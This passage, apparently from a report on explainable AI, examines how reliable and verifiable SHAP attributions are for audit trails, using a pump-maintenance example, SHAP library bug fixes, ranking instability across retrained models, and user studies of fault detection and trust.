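The baseline is easy to archive wrongly because software may save time by using only a sample of the background cases it receives. An engineer who saved 10,000 background cases may therefore not know which ones the software used. The widely used SHAP library started logging a message about this sampling in version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

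The background sample can change which input ranks first. Suppose the background is a set of quiet pumps, a third of which have the service flag, and the case to explain is a vibrating pump that also has the flag. If 30 pumps in a sample of 100 have the flag, the flag gets an attribution of 0.35 and vibration gets 0.33. If 38 have it, the flag gets 0.31 and vibration gets 0.34. Random sampling could easily produce either count.

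Methods that sample sets or orders of inputs add random error. In the pump model with the unflagged, quiet baseline, the flag adds 0.60 if vibration joins first and 0.40 if the flag does. A program that averages the results of n randomly drawn joining orders has a standard error of 0.10/√n, which is 0.02 after 25 draws and 0.01 after 100. Storing the random seed lets an auditor repeat the same draws, but the result will contain the same error. Running a few other seeds shows how large that error might be.

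The output scale is less obvious. A classifier's output can be a probability p or the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and for many boosted-tree models the SHAP library explains the log-odds unless the user asks for probabilities. On that scale the flag gets 2.62 and vibration 1.77, instead of 0.50 and 0.30. The flag still ranks first, but with three inputs the order can change. Suppose the model also reads temperature, and its outputs include these:

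| Inputs present | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Flag | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vibration and temperature | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Flag and temperature | 0.92 | 2.44 |

With three inputs, vibration's attribution minus the flag's is the average of two differences: vibration alone minus the flag alone, and vibration with temperature minus the flag with temperature. For probabilities, the average of −0.10 and 0.06 is −0.02, so the flag ranks first. For log-odds, the average of −0.41 and 1.45 is 0.52, so vibration ranks first. The log-odds scale stretches probabilities close to 0 and 1, so it gives more weight to the difference between 0.92 and 0.98.

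An entry that lists only "TreeSHAP" also doesn't show which variant ran. In the SHAP library, the variant can depend on whether the user supplied background data.

### Errors in the software

Some differences between a stored attribution and a new calculation come from bugs. The release notes for SHAP 0.47.1, from March 2025, list a fix for incorrect SHAP values when data were missing. The error affected tree models used with newer versions of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. SHAP 0.52.0 fixed a similar problem in the GPU version of TreeSHAP. In models built with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, missing values had not always followed the same branch in the explanation as in the model.

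Differences in how a model and its explanation software handle missing values matter for maintenance because sensors fail. Suppose a pump's temperature reading is missing and the model follows a branch that gives a risk of 0.90. If the explanation software follows the other branch, it explains a risk of 0.10 instead of the 0.90 the model predicted.

Adding up the attributions is a quick way to catch such errors, because completeness fixes their total. Here the sum would be 0.80 below that total. The same check would have exposed a constant offset in the totals for some multiclass models, which the May 2026 release also fixed. The SHAP library has an automatic check of this kind, although the check itself needed a repair in version 0.47.1. The check cannot detect errors in how a correct total is divided among the inputs.

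A routine software update can also corrupt a log. Version 0.45.0 of the shap package, released in March 2024, changed the format of SHAP values for models with several outputs from a list to a single array. Asking for item 1 now returns the values for the second case instead of the second class. A script that nobody updated could stop working or, less noticeably, store the wrong numbers.

Version 0.47.0 fixed a summary plot that had shown the wrong figure for models with several classes, so storing the numbers is safer than storing only a plot of them. The release notes do not show how many stored records these bugs affected.

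An auditor may need two versions of the library, the old one to reproduce the record and a corrected one to check whether the record was right. The old version gets harder to install over time. For example, SHAP dropped support for Python 3.9 and 3.10 in November 2025. A team that expects questions in five years should therefore archive the whole software environment, not just a version number.

### Retraining with correlated inputs

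If the original model is lost, an auditor might train a replacement on the same data. The new model can make nearly the same predictions and still rank the inputs differently.

Suppose a pump has two vibration sensors on the same bearing, with almost identical readings. Boosted trees are trained one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. The first tree splits on whichever sensor predicts slightly better in its random sample of the data, and that sensor receives most of the attribution for the information the two share. With another seed, the first tree may split on the other sensor, and most of the attribution would go to that one instead.

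In the simplified model that Caraker and colleagues use, the leading input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times. The real boosted trees they trained used the leading input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth, so its advantage was much smaller than the formula predicts. Random forests train their trees separately, and the ratio approaches 1 as trees are added, but two inputs with nearly equal attributions can still swap ranks.

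The impossibility proof is short. If model A relies more on sensor 1 and model B relies more on sensor 2, a single ranking that puts either sensor first will be wrong for one of the models. So no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining, and also put every pair of inputs in order. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

It rests on the assumption that training can produce both A and B. Caraker and colleagues argue that it can whenever the two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training method doesn't favour either. Each order then comes up half the time. Real sensors are seldom interchangeable. One may sit closer to the bearing and give a cleaner signal, so the order will reverse less often, or never.

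The theorem is also only a limited threat to an audit trail, because a record of model A's recommendation has to match only model A. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining it could change the main reason in a refusal notice. The notice could still be correct about the model that made the decision, and Regulation B requires the factors that the lender actually used. But the notice would be a poor basis for telling the customer that income matters more than debt in general. A plant that retrains its pump model every month has the same problem when it compares this month's top input with last month's.

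### How common the reversals are

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a standard breast-cancer dataset. Two measures of tumour size, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98, and the order of their attributions reversed in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. Average radius and average perimeter have an even higher correlation, 0.99, but their order reversed in only 28% of cases. A high correlation is therefore a reason to test whether a pair's order is stable, but it doesn't show how unstable that order is.

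For a wider survey, they trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. They called a dataset unstable if the ranking order of at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 differed from its usual order in more than 10% of the trainings. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% of the rest.

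The 68% is the share of datasets in which at least one pair of inputs swaps places in the ranking. The paper's introduction presents it as the share in which the most important input changes, which the survey did not measure. The only pair that swaps may be near the bottom of the ranking, and datasets with more inputs have more pairs that might swap. In a separate comparison of 11 datasets, the share of unstable pairs varied: 168 of 435 in the breast-cancer data, 47 of 190 in a credit dataset, and 1 of 28 in data on Californian house prices.

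Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative estimate because an unstable pair can go undetected in 20 trainings. But a fairly stable pair can also look unstable in that many trainings. A pair whose order reverses in 5% of trainings has about a 7.5% chance of reversing in three or more of 20, which is enough to exceed the threshold. Among hundreds of pairs, some will do this by chance, so the true share could be higher or lower than 68%.

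The survey also used averages over hundreds of cases, while an audit trail stores values for single cases. Caraker and colleagues argue that single cases are at least as unstable on average. They assume that averaging doesn't change the gap between two inputs' attributions, but in a particular case one attribution may be much larger than the other. No one has yet measured how often retraining would reverse the top reason for an individual pump or borrower.

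Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed reporting the range of importance that an input can have across all models that predict about equally well. Laberge and colleagues (2023) rank one input above another only when all the good models agree on the order.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models with different seeds and averages each input's absolute SHAP values. Two interchangeable sensors should then get about equal values, and the ranking treats them as tied. On artificial data, using 25 models cut the rate of reversals within groups of correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%.

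The number of models needed depends on the pair. To bring reversals down to 5%, the paper gives

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the two average attributions and σ is how much that gap varies from one training to the next. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which means about 120 models. The paper's summary promises fewer than 1% reversals with 25 models or more, but for this pair the rate with 25 was 29.8%. A cheaper version starts with five models and adds more only for doubtful pairs, and Caraker and colleagues estimate that it would need about 12 on average.

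They recommend accepting the order of two inputs if the average gap is at least 1.96 standard errors, and say that such a pair reverses at most about 2.5% of the time. But their own formula for the reversal rate in single models is Φ(−Z/√M), where Z is the gap in standard errors, M is the number of models and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 25 models and Z = 1.96, it gives 35%. Passing the test is evidence about the order of the averages, but an engineer who trains one more model may well see the opposite order.

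The averaging theory assumes that the models are independent, and exact ties require that each interchangeable input dominates equally often. Even if both conditions hold, the average describes what models of this kind tend to do, not what the deployed model does. If the deployed model relies mostly on sensor 1, and sensor 1 is stuck on an old value, a DASH ranking that shows the two sensors as equal would hide the problem. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend debugging a deployed model by reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability. An audit trail needs the same, because it has to explain the model that made the recommendation.

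### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can also conflict on the same model and case. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem and interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often run into it. The researchers then compared methods that included KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of a case. Pairs of methods often differed in which inputs they ranked highest, or in the order or sign they gave those inputs.

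Practitioners had no principled way to resolve these conflicts. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Some preferred the method with the better-known theory or the more recent publication, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is especially risky in an audit. If a model relies on a hospital tag, the faithful explanation looks wrong, and a reviewer who picks the more sensible one discards the evidence that the model uses the tag.

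Taking a vote among methods is not much better, since methods can agree with each other and still not match the measured effects, as in the GPT-2 experiment. It is more useful to work out what each method measured. The flag's SHAP value of 0.50 and the drop of 0.60 from clearing the flag don't conflict, because they measure different things.

An organisation can at least choose and record its attribution method and settings before it sees any results. Otherwise it can try several and keep the most convenient. A model's owner can also make the model's attributions look harmless, so an outsider needs access to the model as well as the stored attributions to check them.

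### A log entry that someone else can check

The following entry would let an outsider recompute the attributions for the flagged, vibrating pump. The dates and names are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3 December 2026, 08:14: take pump 17 out of service |
| Output and threshold | 0.90; the system recommends removal above 0.80 |
| Model | Version 4.2, with the model file and its cryptographic hash |
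| Inputs as the model received them | Vibration = 1, service flag = 1 |
| Source and age of the inputs | Vibration: sensor 17-A, 08:13 the same day. Flag: maintenance database, set on 11 March 2025 |
| Preparation of the inputs | Code version 2.7; vibration = 1 above 7 mm/s; raw reading 9.2 mm/s |
| Output explained | Probability of failure within 30 days, not log-odds |
| Method | Interventional Shapley values, all input sets, no sampling |
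| Baseline | One reference pump, vibration = 0 and flag = 0; output 0.10 |
| Samples and seed | None needed |
| Software | Archived environment with SHAP 0.52.0, Python 3.12 and the model's own library; ordinary processor |
| Attributions | Flag 0.50, vibration 0.30 |
| Check of the total | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.90 − 0.10 |
| Response | Duty engineer M. Novak accepted the recommendation at 08:31 after seeing the attributions |

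A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The reviewer first recalculates the hash to confirm that the model file is the one in the entry. The reviewer then prepares the raw reading again and runs the model, which should return 0.90, and can recompute the attributions by running the other three combinations of inputs. With a larger model, different processors may produce slightly different decimals, so the team should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept.

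For a model with 30 inputs and a sampled baseline, the log entry must also include the background cases the software actually used, the number of samples and the seed. At a bank, those background cases may be other customers' financial records, which an outside reviewer might have to inspect on the bank's premises.

If the recomputed attributions match the log, the stored numbers follow from the stored model, inputs and settings. A match does not show that this model produced the recommendation, unless the system sealed the hash at the time and someone other than the model's owner can confirm the hash. It also does not show that the engineer read the attributions before accepting the advice, or that a flag should have so much weight. If a mechanic serviced pump 17 in June 2025 and nobody cleared the flag, the flag is wrong but the recomputed values will still match exactly, so the reviewer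 will have to find the mistake in the pump's service history.

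## Whether people understand models and find faults with attributions

A correct attribution doesn't guarantee that people will question the advice it supports. The duty engineer who accepted the advice about pump 17, for example, could have asked whether anyone had serviced the pump since the date on the service flag. Researchers test whether people notice problems by planting a fault in a model or its data and counting how many people find it. They also test understanding with forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from its explanations.

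### Data scientists looking for errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work, then built those problems into a test for 11 others at a large technology company. Each participant received 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP values on a boosted-tree model. The other six used an additive model, which has a separate curve for each input that people can inspect directly. All had a printed tutorial, and the questions directed them to the relevant inputs, for example by asking how age was related to income.

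| Problem | In the test | People who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in bands of 30 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
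| Too few cases | A request to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average. This overstates how much the tools helped, because the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more testing. A participant could, for example, doubt that a model from 1994 still works without seeing an attribution. For the four problems in the data, the table shows 11 successes out of a possible 44. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

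Some people saw the evidence and explained it away. One user of the additive model noticed that being 38 raised the predicted income more than any other age, didn't know why, and concluded that it "makes sense". A SHAP user ran a separate test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and reported complete confidence. The test couldn't expose the error because it used the same altered ages the model had learned from. The plots correctly showed an unusual spike where the model favoured 38-year-olds, but most participants didn't conclude that something was wrong with the data.

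The study had no group without a tool, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or hindered people. Five people used one tool and six used the other, so the study also provides little evidence about which was better.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, recruited through company mailing lists and social media. About half saw the real plots. The others saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the false plots were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to express suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and they considered the model about as ready for use as the others did.

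Across the whole survey, only 18% of respondents rated the model's readiness as low. Many relied on the model's performance figures and their own experience, while others made up explanations to fit the plot. One respondent who saw a false SHAP plot wrote that the highlighted inputs, which included race and marriage, made sense as signs of a high income. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to accept nonsensical explanations. People also read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort.

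Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, found that adding interactive elements to the plots, which designers often do to encourage careful thinking, did not help.

Experience seems to change how people use SHAP more than how well they interpret it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore Titanic passenger data with SHAP plots. Novices let the plots guide their exploration and tended to rely on them too much. Experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted SHAP selectively, though their caution also made them less flexible. On ten multiple-choice questions about the data and model, novices averaged 81% and experts 74%, with similar confidence. With groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were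 young. The study also had no comparison group without SHAP and did not plant a fault for participants to find.

Recruitment problems in that study are a reason for caution about online experiments. In the first round, about 400 people scored highly on a test of AI knowledge, but the researchers found in interviews that most of them lacked that knowledge and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded the round and recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts instead.

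*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports a forward-simulation study of 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, 34 of whom had never used methods like SHAP. A model sorted homes in Boston into low, medium and high price bands. The 22 people in the SHAP group studied three explained examples, then predicted the model's output for two new homes, both of which the model had put in the wrong band. They got 15 of 44 predictions right, about as many as they would have by guessing. Many gave the home's true price band instead of the model's wrong one, so they had perhaps learned something about house prices, but not how this model made mistakes.

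The same people then saw explanations of cases the model had misclassified and of similar cases with a different outcome. When they answered the same questions again, they got 23 of 44 right. Practice may account for part of the gain, but the result suggests that an engineer learns more about a pump model from explanations of its mistakes than from those of its successes.

Part of the difficulty was that each SHAP plot had its own scale, so an input with a tiny attribution could still get a long bar. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Of 20 people whom Jalali and colleagues asked to compare two earlier tasks, 15 found the second one easier, but none of those 15 had answered its questions correctly. In a trial run, people had interpreted the plots using their own ideas about inputs such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the inputs F1 to F5. Control room operators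 see the real names, so they could do the same.

Most of these participants build or analyse models, and none of the tasks involved equipment they looked after. A maintenance engineer might find a SHAP plot harder to read than a data scientist would, but spot an impossible temperature reading much faster.

### Recommending a faulty image model

In the 2022 study that planted hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise a faulty model. Their 200 participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. About half of the 200 had trained a machine-learning model.

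Participants saw results from a model that classified dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on a spurious signal and told the others nothing. Some saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance, such as a striped pattern, affects a class. These were the median ratings:

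| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led people to reject the faulty model. But SmoothGrad lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the midpoint of the scale, while the sound model's rating stayed at 4. The drop was statistically significant. People apparently noticed something in the faulty model's heatmaps and hesitated, which may be useful if it leads to another test before the model goes into service. The training images lowered the ratings of both models, which suggests general doubt rather than detection of a fault.

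Although the warning should have made the task easier, SmoothGrad users still gave the faulty model a 3. Only TCAV users rejected it, with a 2. TCAV produces a score for the suspected signal, whereas people using a heatmap have to judge whether a highlighted area matters. One reason for caution about single-point differences in the table is that people who received the warning but no explanation gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the sound one.

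### Sorting true alerts from false ones

An engineer usually has to judge one recommendation at a time rather than a whole model. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) studied this task with 159 people, mostly students, in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. Every case was an alert, or positive prediction, as when a bank's model flags a payment as fraud, and participants had to decide whether it was right.

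In the first experiment, a model classified people as high earners, and 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course judged whether it was right. For each person, the students saw five facts, the model's confidence and its average confidence. They judged each of ten cases twice, first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them. The researchers treated any difference below five percentage points as too small to matter, and a follow-up statistical test confirmed that this one was below that limit. SHAP values didn't reduce the students' reported mental effort either.

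The second experiment was closer to real alert handling because people saw all the information at once. It involved 57 people, mainly graduate and PhD students who knew the basics of SHAP, and a model that used 13 inputs to predict whether Portuguese pupils would pass mathematics. Again, SHAP did not significantly improve participants' accuracy. This result is weaker evidence that SHAP makes no difference, because the data were compatible with anything from halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them.

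SHAP values changed what people considered. When assessing one pupil, 2 of 20 participants who saw no SHAP values mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a large SHAP value for absences. Weerts and colleagues found no case in which SHAP made people overlook an input they would otherwise have used. In the first experiment, students treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the alert was correct and adjusted the model's confidence when the explanation seemed odd.

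Paying more attention to an input improves a decision only if the person knows something about it that the model doesn't. A student who learns that absences counted heavily still knows only the number of absences, which the model also had. But a maintenance engineer who sees a large attribution for a service flag can look up the last service. These experiments are therefore better evidence about alerts that people judge from the screen alone than about alerts they can investigate.

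### Cases where SHAP helped

People find the missing ages that most of Kaur's data scientists overlooked more easily when they know what to look for. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk could tell if a model's training data contained this error. They practised on 15 examples with feedback, then judged 15 more without feedback. Each group had 20 workers.

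The researchers also trained a computer program to answer the same question from the same information. If the program fails, the explanations probably don't contain the answer. If it succeeds and people fail, the information is there but people can't use it. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Information shown | Program, 1 case | Program, 1,000 cases | People, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
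| SHAP values | 63% | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model's attributions | 65% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 55% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 58% | 67% | 41% |

People who saw SHAP values did significantly better than those who saw only predictions. The gap of 27 percentage points probably overstates the benefit, because the predictions-only group did worse than they would have done by tossing a coin if half the models had the error. Even with SHAP values, people got a third of the answers wrong, although the program shows that the plots contained enough information to answer every question correctly.

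The column for a single case matters most for an audit trail. One set of SHAP values shows little sign of the error, which is obvious in a plot of 1,000 sets. An engineer who opens one stored record at a time could therefore miss a fault that a reviewer would see by plotting a year's records together. The reviewer might not need attributions to find this fault, since a count of people at each age should also show too many at 38.

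The practice round explains much of the difference from the 2020 study. The online workers learned to recognise one known pattern, whereas the data scientists had to think of the error themselves.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could tell if raising one input would raise the model's output. The impossibility theorem shows that people can't rely on SHAP values to answer this question. Those who saw SHAP values were right 41% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 49% for those who saw no explanation. Those who saw LIME, which estimates the model's slope around the case, were right 69% of the time. An explanation can therefore help people with one question but not another, even when they have practised both.

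Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether people could spot a different fault, a model trained on data from the wrong city. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and the researchers measured the accuracy of both on New York listings. An engineer faces a similar choice when a supplier offers a model trained on another plant's pumps.

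Workers who saw SHAP values chose the better model 62% of the time, compared with 55% for workers who saw a placebo, a bar chart of random numbers presented as an explanation. Most of the gain came from the version of the data that included extra inputs such as categories, where SHAP users scored 70% and the placebo group 60%. With only numerical inputs, the scores were 53% and 50%.

The placebo group's 60% is surprisingly high for people with no useful information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants picked the model with the smaller error on the example they saw, a rule that would have been right in six of the ten comparisons. Without a placebo group, the explanations would have appeared to add ten percentage points that may have come from this shortcut.

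### Predicting a model from its heatmaps

Forward simulation has a similar problem, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. Anyone can calculate that output by adding a case's SHAP values to the average output on the baseline, without understanding the model. In an experiment by Hase and Bansal, which Chen and colleagues describe, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting a model's output from 71% to 82%. But the LIME display included the output of a simple imitation of the model, so some participants may have just repeated that output.

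Studies of saliency maps have a different problem, because people can often recognise the object in a photograph whatever the map highlights. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Colin and colleagues let people learn from a model's maps and outputs, then predict its outputs for new images. Maps with better faithfulness scores did not clearly lead to better predictions, and on some datasets led to worse ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that people helped by a model often classified images correctly even when its heatmaps highlighted the wrong place. In an earlier study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, saliency maps improved people's understanding of an image model but were of limited help in predicting its output on new images.

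These comparisons can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because different methods' maps also look different, and a more faithful map might be harder to read. Baer and colleagues therefore made their own heatmaps and varied only how correct they were.

The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through the online platform Prolific. About a third said they had a technical background. Participants saw curves of 200 time points, each overlaid with a heatmap. Every curve was a random walk, which goes up and down by chance, with either a peak or a valley 30 points wide added at a random position. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and curves with an added valley to class B. Because the random walk had its own peaks and valleys, participants needed the heatmap to know which one determined the class.

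A fully correct heatmap covered exactly the 30 points with the added shape. In the other groups, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the added shape. A 70% overlap meant a shift of nine points. The colours and general appearance stayed the same. No heatmap revealed the class, because its position was unrelated to whether the shape was a peak or a valley.

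Each participant worked at one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, learning after each one whether they were right, then for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 on the second set. They then described the rule they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of heatmap | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 14 of 51 |
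| 85% | 0.63 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.53 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than at 100%. It did not drop significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop as large as 0.10, or two extra mistakes in 20. It is unclear whether accuracy fell between 100% and 85%, since the data are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of 0.15.

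The averages don't show how unevenly people performed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others were close to guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

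Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right rule. Nine described a wrong one and two found no pattern, though some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words. Across the four groups, another 23 people described only the highlighted areas and did not mention the curve beneath them.

People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether they had understood. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although average accuracy was barely above guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and in most other cases hardly at all. A company will therefore learn little about its engineers' understanding of the model by asking them whether the heatmaps help.

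### What this means for faithfulness as a goal

Faithfulness mattered in this experiment, because hardly anyone learned the rule from heatmaps that were 70% correct or worse. But a developer could make real technical progress by raising a method's correctness from 55% to 70% without making users any better at predicting the model.

These percentages measure how much a highlighted region overlaps with a known one, so they can't serve as a pass mark for a supplier's method. A score of 0.85 on a deletion test, for example, doesn't correspond to the 85% group. Real attributions also go wrong in other ways, such as scattering weight over many irrelevant points instead of shifting one block. Because every group had a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether the poor ones were merely useless or drew people away from the right part of the curve.

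Even perfectly correct heatmaps weren't enough. A heatmap shows which part of the input influenced the model, but not which feature of that part mattered. If it highlights half a second of a vibration signal, the engineer still has to work out whether the model responded to the height of a peak, its frequency or a gap in the readings. Most participants could not name one simple rule after 20 examples with feedback. An engineer who already knows what a worn bearing looks like might need far less help, and might also recognise the right peak just outside a slightly misplaced heatmap. Neither this experiment nor the 2026 study with the Titanic data tested engineers on equipment they know.

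The larger gap for an audit is that the simulated AI was always right, so a correct heatmap highlighted something that determined the class. If a model has learned to rely on a hospital tag, a correct heatmap highlights the tag, and the reader has to object that it should not matter instead of learning from it. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately to test whether people notice flawed reasoning when a heatmap shows it accurately.

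## Whether attributions change trust, and whether people follow wrong advice

In the heatmap experiment with peaks and valleys, the simulated AI was never wrong, so the experiment could not test whether attributions help people reject bad advice. A study that tests this has to include wrong advice in known cases. It also needs a group that gets the same advice without an explanation, because people may follow a recommendation even without one. The strongest design assigns people to the two groups at random and reports the results for right and wrong advice separately.

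An overall rise in acceptance can't replace that comparison. Suppose two suppliers each add explanations to a pump model, and engineers then follow ten more of each model's recommendations than before. Engineers using the first supplier's charts follow eight more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, while those using the second's follow 14 more right ones and four fewer wrong ones. Higher trust is ambiguous for the same reason, since it is an improvement if engineers had been ignoring a reliable model but dangerous if they stop checking an unreliable one.

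### Acceptance and trust with SHAP values

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports a trial with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They read short case descriptions, made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. Each clinician used three versions of the system, in varying order. One showed only the result, another added SHAP values, and the third added both SHAP values and a clinical explanation of them. The researchers measured acceptance as weight of advice, which is 1 when a clinician adopts the advice completely.

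| Average score | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every score rose with SHAP values and rose again with the clinical explanation. The clinical explanation added about as much to acceptance as the SHAP values had, so clinicians apparently got more from the chart when it was explained in medical terms. Acceptance rose most among senior doctors on the hospital faculty, from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.57 with SHAP values and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. Among clinicians in surgical departments, acceptance barely changed with SHAP values (0.48 to 0.50), and the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant.

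These scores don't separate right advice from wrong advice. A weight of 0.73 is worrying if the system recommended the wrong amount of blood, and the trial can't show which kind of advice the explanations made more persuasive. The trial is good evidence that explanations change doctors' decisions, but not that they improve them.

Other studies disagree about whether explanations raise trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted a system more when it explained its diagnoses in their own professional terms. But clinicians in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reported no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding when a recommendation came with an explanation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust in Healthcare*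 (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar result for British family doctors who used QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk. A bar chart of each input's weight made the doctors no more likely to trust the tool or use its estimates.

Rago and colleagues suspected that SHAP charts were too complicated, so they compared them with a simpler attribution called Occlusion-1, which measures how far the output falls when one input returns to its baseline. In the pump model, the service flag's value is 0.60 under Occlusion-1 and 0.50 under SHAP. Members of the public and medical students rated Occlusion-1 as more trustworthy and easier to understand. But some of them had seen Occlusion-1 results written as sentences, such as one saying that difficulty swallowing increased the risk by about 31%. When both methods appeared as charts, Occlusion-1 had no clear advantage. The use of sentences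 therefore seems to have affected trust more than the method did, and trust scores are a poor guide for an engineer choosing which attribution to store.

People's behaviour is also inconsistent. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 online participants to estimate house prices, then choose between their own estimate and an AI's. Those who saw importance scores for each input chose the AI about as often as those who saw no explanation. People who saw ranges of input values that would change the prediction chose it significantly more often. Choosing the AI was probably a good decision, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

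Individuals can also differ widely in ways that an average doesn't show. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, but the second drop was not statistically significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days.

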